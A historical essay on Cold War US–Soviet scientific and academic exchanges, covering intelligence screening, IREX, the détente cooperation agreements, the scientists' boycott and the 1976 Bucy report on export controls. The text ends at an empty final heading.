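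Checking the accuracy of the screening would have required comparing its forecasts with what actually happened. Defense Department members of the 1974 group wanted a major "damage assessment" of how much technology the country had actually lost through expanded contacts. The United States Intelligence Board report listed the proposal for further discussion because other parts of the government were already conducting or considering similar studies.

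### Coriden's comparison of four countries

The officials who ran the system argued in *Studies in Intelligence* about whether the exchanges were worthwhile. In the summer of 1958, Coriden's *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits* began by comparing how four countries controlled exchanges. The passages on Britain and Canada are blacked out in the CIA's public copy but legible in the version that Lilly (2020), the agency's information coordinator, released under the Freedom of Information Act.

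In Canada, a panel of deputy ministers considered each proposal. The chairman of the country's Joint Intelligence Committee sat on the panel, so intelligence views reached senior officials directly. But the government did not try to run every exchange. When its terms became too demanding, Soviet officials could arrange a private visit instead. Canada had not obtained an exchange in any of its priority fields.

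Britain gave money and authority to a British Council committee of members of parliament, officials and private citizens, and told Moscow to deal with nobody else. This was effective at keeping the British side together, but the intelligence services had little influence on the committee, and the British did not use itineraries to probe sensitive parts of Soviet technology.

Coriden could only guess at how the Soviet system worked. It had a clear aim and ample resources, but internal security officials seemed able to block visits even when the country lost technical knowledge as a result. Negotiations over an itinerary could take six months. Soviet negotiators had first tried loosely planned tours, then conference visits with tours added, then stays of three to six months. They quietly dropped the long stays, at least for a while, when the Americans proposed different fields.

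The American system benefited from good cooperation between agencies and from closed areas that it could trade for access. Its weaknesses were that the government lacked money to guarantee that negotiated visits would take place, and that private hosts invited Soviet guests without asking for anything in return. Coriden, the committee's executive secretary, thought the American advantages were "on balance just a little greater" than those of the other countries. He was evaluating his own work, and he considered only how much intelligence the exchanges produced.

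The Soviets covered Western technical literature thoroughly, yet Coriden reported evidence that visits had made them appreciate some methods they should already have known from it. They apparently had to see these methods in use before they accepted them, as one would expect if know-how passes mainly through personal contact.

### Wylie against the exchanges

Four years later, Wylie argued in *Unfair Exchange* that visits by Soviet scientists in weapons-related fields were against the national interest. His main example was Yuri Popov, a physicist from the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, who came under the interacademy exchange in early 1962 to do research at Harvard and visit other laser laboratories. An American professor who hosted him for a week found him fascinated by a laser that could burn through six razor blades. The professor thought a laser able to destroy a ballistic missile in flight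 was possible within five years, but he did not tell Popov this. Another American physicist, who had dinner with him, reported that Popov read every new publication on lasers and wanted to buy American ruby crystals and a complete laser.

Wylie argued that the Soviet state would let a scientist travel only if it expected to benefit, so Americans had to assume that every visitor was an agent with a list of things to find out. Most Soviet visitors read English well and worked in fields where the United States was ahead. American travellers were volunteers, most knew no Russian, and they saw only what their hosts chose to show them. Soviet scientists who talked too freely risked a military court. Wylie concluded that supporters of these visits should have to prove, with detailed evidence, that most visits had produced a net intelligence gain for the United States.

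He also answered two common defences of the exchanges. One was that a visitor learned little he could not have read. He replied that each visit helped the Soviets make better use of what they read, which fits Coriden's observation. The other was that visitors would go home with a truer picture of America. He replied that Moscow screened out anyone likely to spread such a picture, and that poets or athletes could spread it without taking any science home.

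Wylie's logic is stronger than his evidence. Popov plainly tried to learn a great deal, but much of what the two Americans described was Popov reading published work and asking to buy goods on open sale. Wylie stated as fact, without evidence, that Popov was back in Moscow helping to build a laser weapon. He also asked his opponents for detailed proof that the United States had gained from the exchanges, though his own case relied on presuming that the Soviet Union had.

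### McGrath's reply

McGrath granted most of Wylie's premises. He even cited the interagency committee's latest annual report, which judged that the Soviets "could have realized a slight net gain" from scientific exchanges. The exception was atomic energy, where careful negotiation had given the United States the advantage.

McGrath thought Wylie was looking at only one part of a larger bargain. In four years the exchange agreement had involved 7,000 people in more than 615 projects. Over the same period, more than 35,000 American tourists had visited the Soviet Union, while 1,200 Soviet tourists had visited the United States. The Soviets had opened their territory in a way unimaginable under Stalin, which helped American intelligence as well as diplomacy. The committee's annual calculation of gain and loss left out exhibitions, films, broadcasts and tourism, from which McGrath thought the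 United States gained more than the Soviets did. He also pointed out that screeners tried to confine visitors to basic rather than applied research.

Wylie assumed that the United States could have exchanged performers and tourists with the Soviet Union without also exchanging scientists. McGrath said that Washington could not have negotiated the agreement without the scientific exchanges, because Moscow signed it to gain access to Western science, and that tighter restrictions would bring retaliation and perhaps end the programme. The history of the negotiations supports him, since the Soviet side had asked mainly for technical visits from the start. Even so, Washington could refuse the most sensitive visits and keep the agreement, as it did with the computer requests.

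McGrath's estimate of a slight loss came from the body responsible for preventing losses, and it concerned information rather than weapons. Neither he nor Wylie traced anything a visitor had learned to a Soviet military system.

### What Americans brought back

American intelligence learned from both travellers and hosts. Insisting on reciprocity got Americans into Soviet installations that none had visited before, according to Coriden. Soviet refusals showed which places Moscow was most sensitive about. Wylie's account of Popov also includes American gains that Wylie did not count. Popov told his host that the Lebedev Institute had a ruby laser, which apparently could not match the American one, and told the other physicist that American ruby crystals were better than Soviet ones. The CIA therefore got some idea of how advanced Soviet laser work was from a man Wylie regarded as a skilled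 collector.

Tourists could also be useful to US intelligence. In a note in the journal issue that Lilly released, an anonymous American tourist describes getting to know a young woman in a Moscow second-hand bookshop and buying a classified five-volume Soviet history of the war with Germany. In Leningrad he bought another classified history and a staff-college study after flashing a Soviet officer's identification-card holder. American analysts had not known that some of these works existed.

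In 1982 Deutch and colleagues cited "significant intelligence reporting of Soviet military technology" from American participants in scientific exchanges. They also heard that information flowed much more evenly when both sides sent experienced scientists rather than junior people, although briefings before departure might still give Soviet visitors an edge. This is plausible, since a senior researcher can better interpret a half-finished apparatus or a question that a colleague avoids. The unclassified memorandum names no weapon or discovery, so outsiders can tell that the gains were real but not how large they were.

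### The danger to scholars

Collecting intelligence from travellers carried a risk that the committee's estimates left out. Soviet officials controlled an American student's access to archives and travel, and they had a reason to refuse his requests or expel him if they thought he would report to the CIA when he got home. The Inter-University Committee therefore kept its distance from US intelligence. Byrnes records in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that government officials never saw an application, although the State Department checked applicants' names. In 1957 the committee also turned away well-qualified applicants from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did a great deal of government work.

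These precautions did not convince Moscow. When American scholars set up a group in 1958 to talk with officials about matters such as importing Soviet books, the Soviets took it for a means of government control over Russian studies. In October 1966 the government newspaper *Izvestia* accused Marshall Shulman, an associate of Harvard's Russian Research Center, of blackmail and espionage while he was in Moscow for a month to discuss disarmament. The Harvard Crimson's *Exchange Official Scores Izvestia* (1966) reported that Byrnes, then the committee's chairman, protested to the Soviet education ministry that the "unwarranted and irresponsible" attack endangered the exchange.

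Even a false charge of spying could do this damage, and debriefing made such charges easier to believe. The Soviets required their own visitors to report on their trips, so they had little reason to think that Americans did not. Official delegations were less exposed because they stayed only briefly and both governments expected them to report. Some scientists also objected on principle. Wylie quotes a letter from Patrick Wall, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had refused to tell a CIA officer where certain foreign neurophysiologists' research was heading. Wall said he would have answered the same questions from a colleague without hesitation. Wylie took this as proof that the exchange was lopsided, but colleagues might soon have talked less to a scientist known to pass on their conversations.

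### Where the screening was weak

COMEX had most influence over visits that the US government paid for, because the government received the research programme well before the visitor arrived. Deutch and colleagues explain that limits on privately funded visits depended much more on the host's cooperation, and by 1982 private exchanges were increasing. They add that the government had not yet denied visas because of expected technology loss. This seems to conflict with the State Department's earlier refusals of Soviet nominees in fields close to military work. The most likely explanation is that the department could reject nominees in the official exchange before they applied for visas. It had no such opportunity with guests whom American laboratories invited on their own.

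American travel restrictions did not apply to East Europeans, which left another gap, and the restrictions on Soviet visitors were hard to enforce. When the intelligence agencies reviewed their procedures in 1974, they had not yet looked specifically at Eastern Europe. They were already struggling with the extra Soviet visits that détente had brought, and some departments had cut their exchange staff while visits were increasing. The United States Intelligence Board report warned that the agencies' contribution would get worse if staffing only stayed the same.

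Screening also suffered because reports on Soviet visitors and on Americans' trips abroad often arrived late, and sometimes not at all, even when a government contract required them. As a result, the committee lost intelligence and the chance to learn which of its worries had been justified.

Deutch and colleagues found that some intelligence officers who read the reports knew little about how research worked and grew suspicious of Soviet visitors who spent a lot of time in the library or seemed less than devoted to their projects. Most American researchers would have looked suspicious by that standard. The officers' unfamiliarity with research helps explain why the Corson panel wanted COMEX to have academic advisers.

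## IREX and the détente agreements, 1968–1979

By 1967 the people running the Inter-University Committee at Indiana University were tired, and some of its member universities had become jealous of one another. The committee's main grant from the Ford Foundation would run out in 1970. The American Council of Learned Societies had also found that its own small exchange took too much staff time. Ford supported both organisations, and its officers had long regretted that so many groups were doing similar work.

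According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, the universities asked a group under Ivo Lederer of Stanford in March 1967 to plan the committee's future. More than a hundred scholars took part in the review. The group proposed a new exchange board, IREX, under the Council and the Social Science Research Council, and the universities agreed unanimously in April 1968. IREX took over the Council's exchange and most of Ford's exchanges that July, and the committee's programmes a year later. Ford remained the largest backer, giving the committee and IREX almost $7 million between 1953 and 1974, more than they received from the State Department and the National Endowment for the Humanities.

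IREX was now the single negotiator for Americans in the humanities and social sciences, dealing with both the Soviet education ministry and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The US National Academy of Sciences did not join this arrangement, so natural scientists still negotiated separately. The universities also lost much of their control. IREX had its office in Manhattan rather than on a campus, and university representatives, who had once set policy at the annual meetings, now heard reports there instead.

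### What IREX ran

In May 1977, IREX's director, Allen Kassof, described its work to the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a group of legislators and officials that monitored the 1975 Helsinki accords (*Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1977). In the accords, 35 governments had promised to respect human rights and ease the movement of people and ideas. IREX ran three exchanges with the Soviet ministry: one for graduate students and young faculty, one for senior scholars, and one for language teachers. It ran a fourth with the Soviet Academy and others with every communist country in Eastern Europe except Albania. In 1975–76, 164 Americans and 168 Soviet and East European scholars took part.

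The main Soviet programme remained small. The ministry accepted 38 young Americans for 1973–74, 50 for 1974–75 and 52 for 1975–76, so détente did little more than return the exchange to its size in the early 1960s. In most years from 1958 to 1975, Iceland sent more students to the United States than the Soviet Union did.

IREX also inherited the old imbalance between scientists and historians. *Academic Détente* (Zhuk 2013) reports that about 40 Soviet graduate students or young faculty came each year for one or two semesters, and ten or more professors for two to five months, most of them in science or engineering. Between 1969 and 1975, the State Department refused 17 of roughly 250 Soviet nominees, always because their fields were close to national security. The refusal rate was about 7 percent, compared with about 10 percent under the committee.

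IREX tried to broaden the range of fields in its exchanges by setting up a joint commission on the social sciences and humanities with the Soviet Academy in 1974. The commission's projects included a comparison of long-lived people in the Caucasus and in selected American counties. According to Zhuk, about 80 people eventually traveled each way every year for the commission's work, usually for a week. The number of Soviet specialists on American history and politics visiting the United States also rose sharply in the 1970s. These visitors were of little use for weapons development, though they presumably helped Soviet officials understand the United States.

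By 1976 a shortage of American money was as much of an obstacle as Soviet policy. Kassof testified that IREX had almost failed to fund the number of places promised in the government agreement, and that an appeal to the White House and an emergency Ford grant had prevented the shortfall. IREX renewed its East European agreements at reduced levels. Kassof was asking Congress for money, which gave him a reason to stress both the danger to the exchanges and the new Soviet enthusiasm for them. IREX had been gloomier in its report for 1972–73, concluding that détente "has not solved any fundamental problems of scholarly contact with the Soviet Union".

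### Bargaining over placements

Ministry officials were due in New York on 12 May 1973 to discuss where each scholar would work. The ministry postponed the talks because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was visiting the United States that summer. IREX and the American embassy in Moscow heard nothing about the officials' arrival until 9 July. The two sides settled the assignments in mid-August, although some scholars were supposed to leave that month.

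Byrnes puts the total delay at twelve weeks, which left doctoral students very little time to find out which city they would live in and which archives they might be able to use. IREX could have cancelled the year's exchange in protest, but that would have hurt the same students. Of the 38 Americans the ministry accepted that year, only one got a place in an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

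IREX had more success when it could withhold something specific. Slow Soviet replies had reduced American nominations of senior scholars from 69 to 37 over three years. After IREX threatened to end that exchange, the ministry accepted all the nominees for 1974–75 reasonably quickly. In January 1975 the ministry announced that American married couples would pay an extra thirty roubles a month for their rooms. IREX said it would deduct the cost from its support for Soviet visitors, and the ministry backed down.

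A dispute with the Soviet Academy that spring escalated further. The Soviet government denied a visa to an American whom the Academy had already accepted. IREX at first declined to request a visa for a Soviet scholar in the same programme, but relented when his institution pleaded for him. It then refused another Soviet scholar, whose behaviour on an earlier visit had put off his American hosts. The Academy rejected two more Americans, but accepted them both after IREX suspended the programme.

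Byrnes, the committee's former chairman, thought IREX was softer on Moscow than the committee had been, but his own figures do not show that a softer approach did any harm. The ministry refused about eight young Americans a year in the late 1960s and about four a year in IREX's first years, and it accepted every nominee for 1974–75. Détente probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The ministry also began to admit people with topics it had previously refused, such as the tsarist police, Soviet day-care centres and young people's attitudes to work. But admission did not guarantee access. The ministry promised a place in Lvov, the main city of Galicia, to an American studying nationalism in the region. When he arrived in August 1975, he learned that he would be working in Leningrad. Another scholar, studying changes in the Uzbek language, spent about seven months trying to get into an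 archive in Tashkent and was allowed in for one day.

Kassof told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that most of these obstacles were not designed to hamper Americans. Soviet scholars faced the same secrecy, and visitors from other communist countries often had worse conditions. If he was right, Americans could win a place or a visa by threatening to exclude Soviet visitors, but they were unlikely to change how Soviet archives worked.

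### The eleven agreements

President Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow in May 1972, and their governments began a second kind of exchange alongside the academic one. By 1974 they had signed eleven cooperation agreements. One covered science and technology in general, and the others covered agriculture, atomic energy, energy, the artificial heart, environmental protection, housing, medicine, oceanography, space and transport. American government agencies ran most of them. Under the science and technology agreement, a joint commission supervised working groups on subjects including energy and the use of computers in management.

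At first there were far more meetings than joint research. About 150 people took part in the science and technology agreement's working groups in 1973, but after three years only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under it, according to Byrnes. Oceanographers made more progress. According to an assessment in a Congressional Research Service report (1977), the oceans agreement had greatly helped to bring Soviet scientists into POLYMODE, a large joint study of ocean eddies. Americans had proposed most of the ocean projects. It was harder for them to take up a big Soviet idea quickly, because an agency would first have to find interested scientists and have their proposals reviewed.

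By the end of the decade some groups had a settled routine, which Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, described in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). The two sides agreed on a plan, worked on it mostly in their own laboratories, and met from time to time to compare results. They sometimes exchanged materials for testing, and each side paid its own costs.

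One of the most advanced projects concerned magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing very hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. Experiments at the Institute of High Temperatures in Moscow gave American engineers information for designing their own facilities. The Americans built a channel, the component the gas flows through, to send to the Soviet Union.

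Joint projects under the détente agreements were very different from a scholar's year in a Leningrad library. A historian chose her own question and worked alone, so the Soviet government lost nothing if an archivist refused her a file. In a joint project, both governments had chosen the goal and each wanted the other's data, so either could respond to a broken promise by stopping work. The same specialists also met repeatedly and could ask about details that never reached a journal, but a week-long meeting offered less chance to pick up know-how than a Soviet engineer's year in an American laboratory. The Bucy report of 1976 nevertheless raised concerns about the joint commissions, because they brought the two countries' specialists together regularly in applied fields.

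The United States sometimes stopped joint work when the Soviets broke their commitments. Soviet officials repeatedly broke a commitment to give Americans access to technology for moving ships through ice, apparently because the Soviet navy considered it too sensitive. The Americans ended cooperation on that subject and renewed the transport agreement for two years instead of five. In June 1979 the Soviets agreed to exchange regional forecasts of energy production and use for the next twenty years, then failed to do so. The Americans dropped joint work on solar and thermal energy.

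### Who gained

Press gave the most concrete figures for American gains. He said that Soviet methods of treating wastewater would have cost $55 million to develop in the United States, and that Soviet results on nuclear fusion had saved American researchers up to two years and about $10 million. These are estimates from an official defending a programme his government ran. He gave no matching estimate of Soviet savings, so the figures show that the United States gained something, but not that it gained more than the Soviet Union.

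The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Carl Kaysen to review its own exchange. Loren Graham, a Columbia historian of Soviet science who was writing up the panel's work, testified in May 1977, shortly before the panel finished. He spoke for himself but tried to convey the majority view among American scientists who knew the exchanges.

Most American participants thought the United States was ahead in most fields, but they found Soviet work good enough to justify a visit, and in mathematics it was among the best in the world. They valued the exchange less for its research than for what they learned about Soviet science and for its effect on relations between the countries. Graham added that these political benefits depended on good science, because American scientists were volunteers and would stop going if the work was poor. Applications were already few, and their quality had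 declined somewhat, partly because of Soviet restrictions.

Graham also objected to asking whether the United States got as much as it gave. Unlike someone who trades goods, he said, someone who shares an idea still has it and may improve it through the other person's criticism. This argument does not settle the dispute over lead time, because two rivals can both learn from a conversation while the gap between them narrows. Graham accepted that the benefits were often unequal in military and commercial technology. He thought the record of the eleven agreements was "quite checkered" and that the government should drop some of the projects.

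His evidence was largely the opinions of participants, who were likely to think an exchange worthwhile because they had chosen to take part. They could judge Soviet mathematics well, but they were not in a position to know what a Soviet visitor's ministry did with his report.

Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about the academic exchange. He thought American mathematicians and physicists had benefited, sometimes significantly, and that doctors had learned from Soviet research on high blood pressure, immunology and blood diseases, but that the largest American gain was knowledge of the Soviet Union itself. A dozen American scholars had lived and studied there by 1955, and by 1975 more than a thousand had spent at least two months there. They generally came home more critical of the Soviet system. The exchanges were inexpensive for the American side, which had spent less than $50 million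 over seventeen years on those with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe combined.

The Twentieth Century Fund's *Raised Curtain*, also from 1977, covered performers and artists as well as scholars. It combined a task force's recommendations with a background paper in which Herbert Kupferberg assessed the exchanges' economic and artistic results.

### Boycott or contact

Andrei Sakharov was the father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He and Igor Tamm also proposed confining fusion fuel with magnetic fields, the principle behind the Soviet tokamak reactor. By 1973 he was well known for defending people the authorities had threatened or imprisoned, and forty members of the Soviet Academy signed a statement condemning him.

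Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, cabled his Soviet counterpart that September to warn that harassing or detaining Sakharov would have "severe effects" on relations between the two countries' scientists. He explained that the recent agreements depended on the goodwill of individual Americans.

Many American scientists lost that goodwill as the decade went on. Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had founded a Moscow group to monitor Soviet compliance with the Helsinki accords, was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who had tried to emigrate, also went to prison. In response, the Association for Computing Machinery and a group of 2,400 scientists suspended contact with Soviet scientists until their imprisoned colleagues were free. Graham had estimated in 1977 that about 10 percent of the Americans in the interacademy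 exchange would no longer take part, and predicted that more arrests could quickly raise the number.

Besides the imprisonments, the boycotters objected to how Soviet officials chose which scientists could travel abroad. Officials favored scientists who caused no trouble, so Americans who welcomed these visitors were helping to reward political obedience. Officials also kept some of the best researchers at home, so the visitors were often not the scientists most worth meeting. In January 1980, several members of Congress wrote to the Soviet chief prosecutor that communication benefited science only if it was between equals and opened up further research, and that these benefits did not justify accepting violations of scientists' rights.

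Most American scientists disapproved of Soviet repression but still favoured contact, because they thought isolation from the West would be the worst outcome for dissidents. Americans in Moscow could visit scientists who had lost their posts, tell them about new research and show that colleagues abroad had not forgotten them. They also brought back news of how the authorities were treating these scientists. Graham noted that this news then became an argument for ending the visits. He recommended keeping the existing exchanges but refusing to expand them without freer access. He also wanted fewer travelling delegations and more joint research and symposia. Americans could name the Soviet specialists who ought to attend these and notice who was missing.

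It is hard to tell whether contact protected anyone. Handler believed his 1973 cable had given Sakharov "some small measure of protection", and Sakharov did remain in Moscow for another six years. But Handler also thought Sakharov's standing as a physicist had protected him, and Orlov and Shcharansky went to prison while the exchanges were running. The cable was a threat to withdraw cooperation, so if it worked, it was because the Soviets wanted the exchanges and had reason to believe Americans might abandon them.

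The two camps therefore needed each other more than one would guess from their arguments. Handler opposed a general boycott, but he told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that he welcomed individual refusals because they gave him more leverage in meetings with Soviet officials. Press reported some improvement by 1979. After Americans had insisted on reciprocity for years, the Soviets had begun to send younger and more able scientists, including Jewish scientists, on long visits.

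The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led the general exchanges agreement to lapse. A few weeks after the invasion, on 22 January 1980, the Soviet authorities arrested Sakharov and exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Handler postponed all joint seminars but let individual scientists decide by their own conscience whether to make visits. One scientist who was about to leave for the Soviet Union asked Handler what he would do, and Handler said he would not go.

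The academy's council later voted on the matter, and the journal Nature ran the headline *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. But some exchanges continued. The interacademy programme fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council attributes the decline to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme, so it is poor evidence of how many scientists joined the boycott.

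## The Bucy report of 1976

Détente brought trade as well as exchanges, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union and its allies were less interested in buying Western products than in learning to make them. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering asked the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, what this meant for export controls. The board responded with *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy. Bucy, an executive vice president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, chaired the task force that wrote it.

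The task force had fifteen members, nine from government (including one from the CIA) and six from companies. Four subcommittees each studied one industry: airframes, jet engines, instruments, and solid-state devices such as transistors and integrated circuits. Most subcommittee members were senior people from firms in the industry they studied, including Boeing, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard. Gordon Moore, an executive vice president of Intel, sat on the solid-state subcommittee. Nobody on the task force or the subcommittees came from a university.

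Each subcommittee looked at how its industry worked in the United States, Europe and East Asia, assessed what communist countries could already do, and reviewed how firms transferred technology abroad. The subcommittees reported in August 1975, and the task force turned their conclusions into six findings in February 1976.

### Know-how before products

The task force's first finding was that export controls should mainly protect design and manufacturing know-how, which it described as "the detail of how to do things". It considered everything else secondary, including most applied research. A country that learns to build jet engines, rather than just buying one, can make more and improve on them. The seller also cannot take know-how back if relations deteriorate.

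The jet-engine makers thought their know-how lay mostly in design and development, because the underlying science was largely public. The semiconductor makers thought theirs lay in manufacturing. The airframe and instrument makers emphasised the experience of whole organisations, which they called "corporate memory".

The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- **Arrays of know-how**, meaning detailed instructions for designing and making a range of products, usually with a lot of teaching. The receiver gets nearly all of current American practice in a fairly short time.
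- **Keystone equipment**, meaning a machine that completes a production line. If a factory can buy nine of its ten machines anywhere and the tenth only from the United States, the tenth is the keystone.
- **Products that come with extensive information** on how to operate, apply or maintain them. Computers and jet engines were typical cases, although the know-how passed on in this way was usually some years old.

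### Active and passive mechanisms

The second finding was that technology transfer is most effective when the donor actively helps. In an active relationship, the receiver asks for specific information, tries it out, runs into new problems and asks again. This usually takes several years, until the receiver can do the work. In a passive relationship, the receiver gets only information or products that the donor has already made widely available. These may show which approaches are worth pursuing, but the receiver's engineers still have to work out how to make the product.

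The Defense Science Board task force ranked seventeen mechanisms of technology transfer from most to least effective. The right-hand column adds explanations that are not in the task force's report.

| Rank | Mechanism | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turnkey factories | A complete plant, ready to run |
| 2 | Licences with extensive teaching effort | Permission to make a product, and thorough instruction |
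| 3 | Joint ventures | A business run together with the donor |
| 4 | Technical exchange with ongoing contact | Repeated discussion between specialists |
| 5 | Training in high-technology areas | Instruction for its own staff |
| 6 | Processing equipment with know-how | Production machinery, and help in using it |
| 7 | Engineering documents and technical data | Drawings, specifications and procedures |
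| 8 | Consulting | Advice from an expert |
| 9 | Licences with know-how | Permission to make a product, and some instruction |
| 10 | Documented proposals | A sales offer with technical papers |
| 11 | Processing equipment without know-how | Production machinery alone |
| 12 | Commercial visits | A look at a firm and a talk with its staff |
| 13 | Licences without know-how | Permission to use a patent |
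| 14 | Sale of products without maintenance and operations data | The finished article |
| 15 | Undocumented proposals | A sales offer without technical papers |
| 16 | Commercial literature | Brochures and catalogues |
| 17 | Trade exhibits | Products on display |

The task force marked the top band of the chart, which included technical exchange with ongoing contact, for tight control. All four subcommittees gave the highest rating to such exchange, turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. The task force considered documented proposals, processing equipment without know-how, and commercial visits moderately effective. It rated the last five mechanisms, including trade exhibits and commercial literature, low in effectiveness and marked them for decontrol.

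Licences appear at ranks 2, 9 and 13 because arrangements called licences can transfer very different amounts of know-how. A patent licence may only give a company legal permission to use a process it has already worked out, while a licence that comes with years of teaching can give the recipient the know-how to build an industry.

The task force said that a receiver can use even the most active help only if it has a clear and adequately funded goal, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and an industry able to supply parts, instruments and machinery. It believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met these conditions in the four industries, but did not present the evidence. The Corson panel later had more doubts about how well Soviet industry absorbed what it acquired.

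### Revolutionary and evolutionary advances

The third finding was that, to protect lead time, the United States should refuse exports that would give the receiving country a revolutionary advance, but could approve those that would give it only an evolutionary one. Evolutionary advances are the small improvements engineers make in daily practice, while revolutionary advances are jumps that come from new concepts.

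The task force illustrated this with curves of technological capability against experience or time. The steepest, the "teaching path", was for a country with adequate industry that received active help from abroad. Below it was the "nominal gain path", for a country with adequate industry and research support comparable to America's, but no imported technology. The lowest was the "slow advance path", for a country with limited industry and research and no active help. Another chart showed a revolutionary advance as a jump from one gently rising line to a higher one.

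The curves were sketches, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose American factories in some field score 100 for capability, while Soviet factories score 60 and improve by 10 points a year through their own work and what has become common knowledge. The Soviet factories will reach the present American level in four years, which is the American lead time. If an American firm taught them its methods, they would improve by 20 points a year and the lead time would fall to two years.

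If the United States waits four years before allowing the sale, American factories will have reached 120 and Soviet factories 100, so the lead time will have fallen to two years even without a sale. Teaching would then cut it to one year. The sale does less damage at that point because the lead is already smaller.

Finally, suppose American engineers invent a process that takes their factories straight from 100 to 160. Soviet factories, still at 60, would need ten years to catch up by small improvements, if the old process could ever get them that far. If an American firm could teach them the new process in two years, the sale would shorten the American lead by eight years.

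| Invented case | Lead time without the sale | Lead time with the sale | Lead time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvements, sale now | (100 − 60) ÷ 10 = 4 years | (100 − 60) ÷ 20 = 2 years | 2 years |
| Small improvements, sale in four years | (120 − 100) ÷ 10 = 2 years | (120 − 100) ÷ 20 = 1 year | 1 year |
| New American process, sale now | (160 − 60) ÷ 10 = 10 years | 2 years (assumed) | 8 years |

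When both countries are improving the same basic technology, the gap between them narrows whatever the government does. The task force therefore wanted officials to compare what the receiving country would gain from an export with what it would soon get anyway. It wanted them to flatly refuse to export the key elements of a revolutionary advance. Such an advance is easier to protect because few people understand it at first, and those people know it is valuable.

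The two categories are less distinct than the rule implies. The task force pointed out that many small improvements can add up to a lead so large that selling them all at once has the same effect as selling a breakthrough. If Soviet factories in the example scored 20 instead of 60, the first sale would shorten the American lead by four years rather than two, even though it involved no breakthrough. An official applying the rule would therefore still have to estimate the lead time. That meant knowing what Soviet factories were doing and how fast they were improving, which was hard to find out from Washington.

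The task force also did not specify how many years of technological lead should lead officials to refuse an export. A consultants' study for the Pentagon from around 1981, *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process* by Van Atta, Lade and Cauley, gave "five or more years" as an example of a significant lead.

### Fewer controls on products

The Bucy report called for abolishing many export controls as well as tightening others, though people often remember only the tightening. The Commerce Department's export office received more than two hundred licence requests a day. About a tenth were for communist countries, and the office dealt with only about 35 percent of those within three weeks. The task force complained that officials gave product sales as much scrutiny as transfers of know-how. Because sales were far more numerous, officials had little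 time left for the transfers that mattered.

The fourth finding was that existing law and CoCom could protect lead time if the government used them more selectively. The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to manufacture it, so it wanted officials to consider what a product would enable its buyer to do and to approve most commercial sales quickly. It suggested answering 90 percent of requests within ten days and wanted to shorten CoCom's lists drastically. It accepted that some undesirable transfers of technology would occur.

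The report was much harsher about know-how. Some CoCom members had legal authority to control goods but not technical data, and technology had leaked through exceptions, ambiguous wording and "perhaps" deliberate violations. The task force wanted the United States to withhold further know-how from any ally that let critical technology through. Neutral countries would get only what the United States was willing to give communist countries directly, which would have put Sweden and Switzerland on the same footing as the Soviet Union.

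The fifth finding was that the government could not rely on a buyer's promises once the buyer had the know-how. An exporter could often get a licence by stating that the product was for civilian use or by agreeing to safeguards. For a large computer, the seller might have to keep staff on site and report each month on how the buyer used the machine. But a seller who reported a violation would be informing on his customer, perhaps while his staff were in that customer's country without diplomatic protection. People who ran a computer for civilian purposes also learned skills they could later use in military work, which inspections could not prevent.

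The sixth finding was that officials examined every application separately because they had no agreed criteria. The task force wanted the Defense Department to decide in advance which technologies were critical, with help from specialists in government and industry. For each technology, they would identify the key processes and machines, track how fast it was advancing, and set the conditions for relaxing controls. This proposal became the Militarily Critical Technologies List.

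The task force also wanted the department to identify fields in which communist countries were ahead, so that Americans could demand technology in exchange for their own. Its subcommittees found no such opportunities in their four industries. Their finding does not contradict Frank Press's report that the United States gained from joint research on fusion and wastewater, because the subcommittees were asking whether American manufacturers could learn anything from Soviet factories.

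### What it left out about scientific exchanges

Bucy wrote in his covering memorandum that technology transfer through the US–Soviet joint commissions was "an area of concern", but that the task force had neither studied it nor developed recommendations. The task force considered only the mechanisms that industrial firms encountered. Its ranking therefore omits government scientific exchanges, and it also omits espionage, which the Pentagon later judged to be the Soviets' main source of significant Western technology.

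The Defense Science Board task force wrote that government exchanges "obviously" had the potential to transfer technology effectively, and recommended monitoring them to make sure they were consistent with export restrictions. It described the exchanges as fairly recent, which was true of the joint commissions, but the academic exchange was eighteen years old by 1976.

The task force was also worried about communist countries' citizens training at advanced American institutes and laboratories. Export law already applied to technology of American origin that they took home, but their teachers might not know this, and the government might not know what they had learned. In the last pages of the report, the task force asked the Defense Department for a comprehensive study of active mechanisms that export officials did not normally see. It wanted the study to cover:

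- government scientific exchanges
- the training of communist countries' citizens at important American university and institute laboratories
- Americans who worked as consultants to communist countries
- Americans who helped run foreign firms that supplied embargoed technology
- know-how that the United States passed on when it sold weapons abroad

The task force ranked arrangements between firms by how well they transfer know-how for design and production, so an academic exchange did not necessarily belong at rank 4 (technical exchange with ongoing contact). A Soviet engineer who spent a year in an American laboratory had such contact, but if the laboratory was doing basic research, he might have learned a great deal that was of little use in a factory. An official therefore had to ask both how closely the visitor would work with his hosts and what they were working on. By the task force's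 reasoning, a month spent improving the yield of a chip production line was more worrying than a year of theoretical physics.

In the dispute over universities, officials could cite the report's warning about exchanges and laboratory training, while scientists could cite its judgement that research generally mattered much less to a country's strategic capability than design and manufacturing did. The task force had no academic member who could explain which university laboratories, if any, worked close enough to production to be a concern.

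### How good the evidence was

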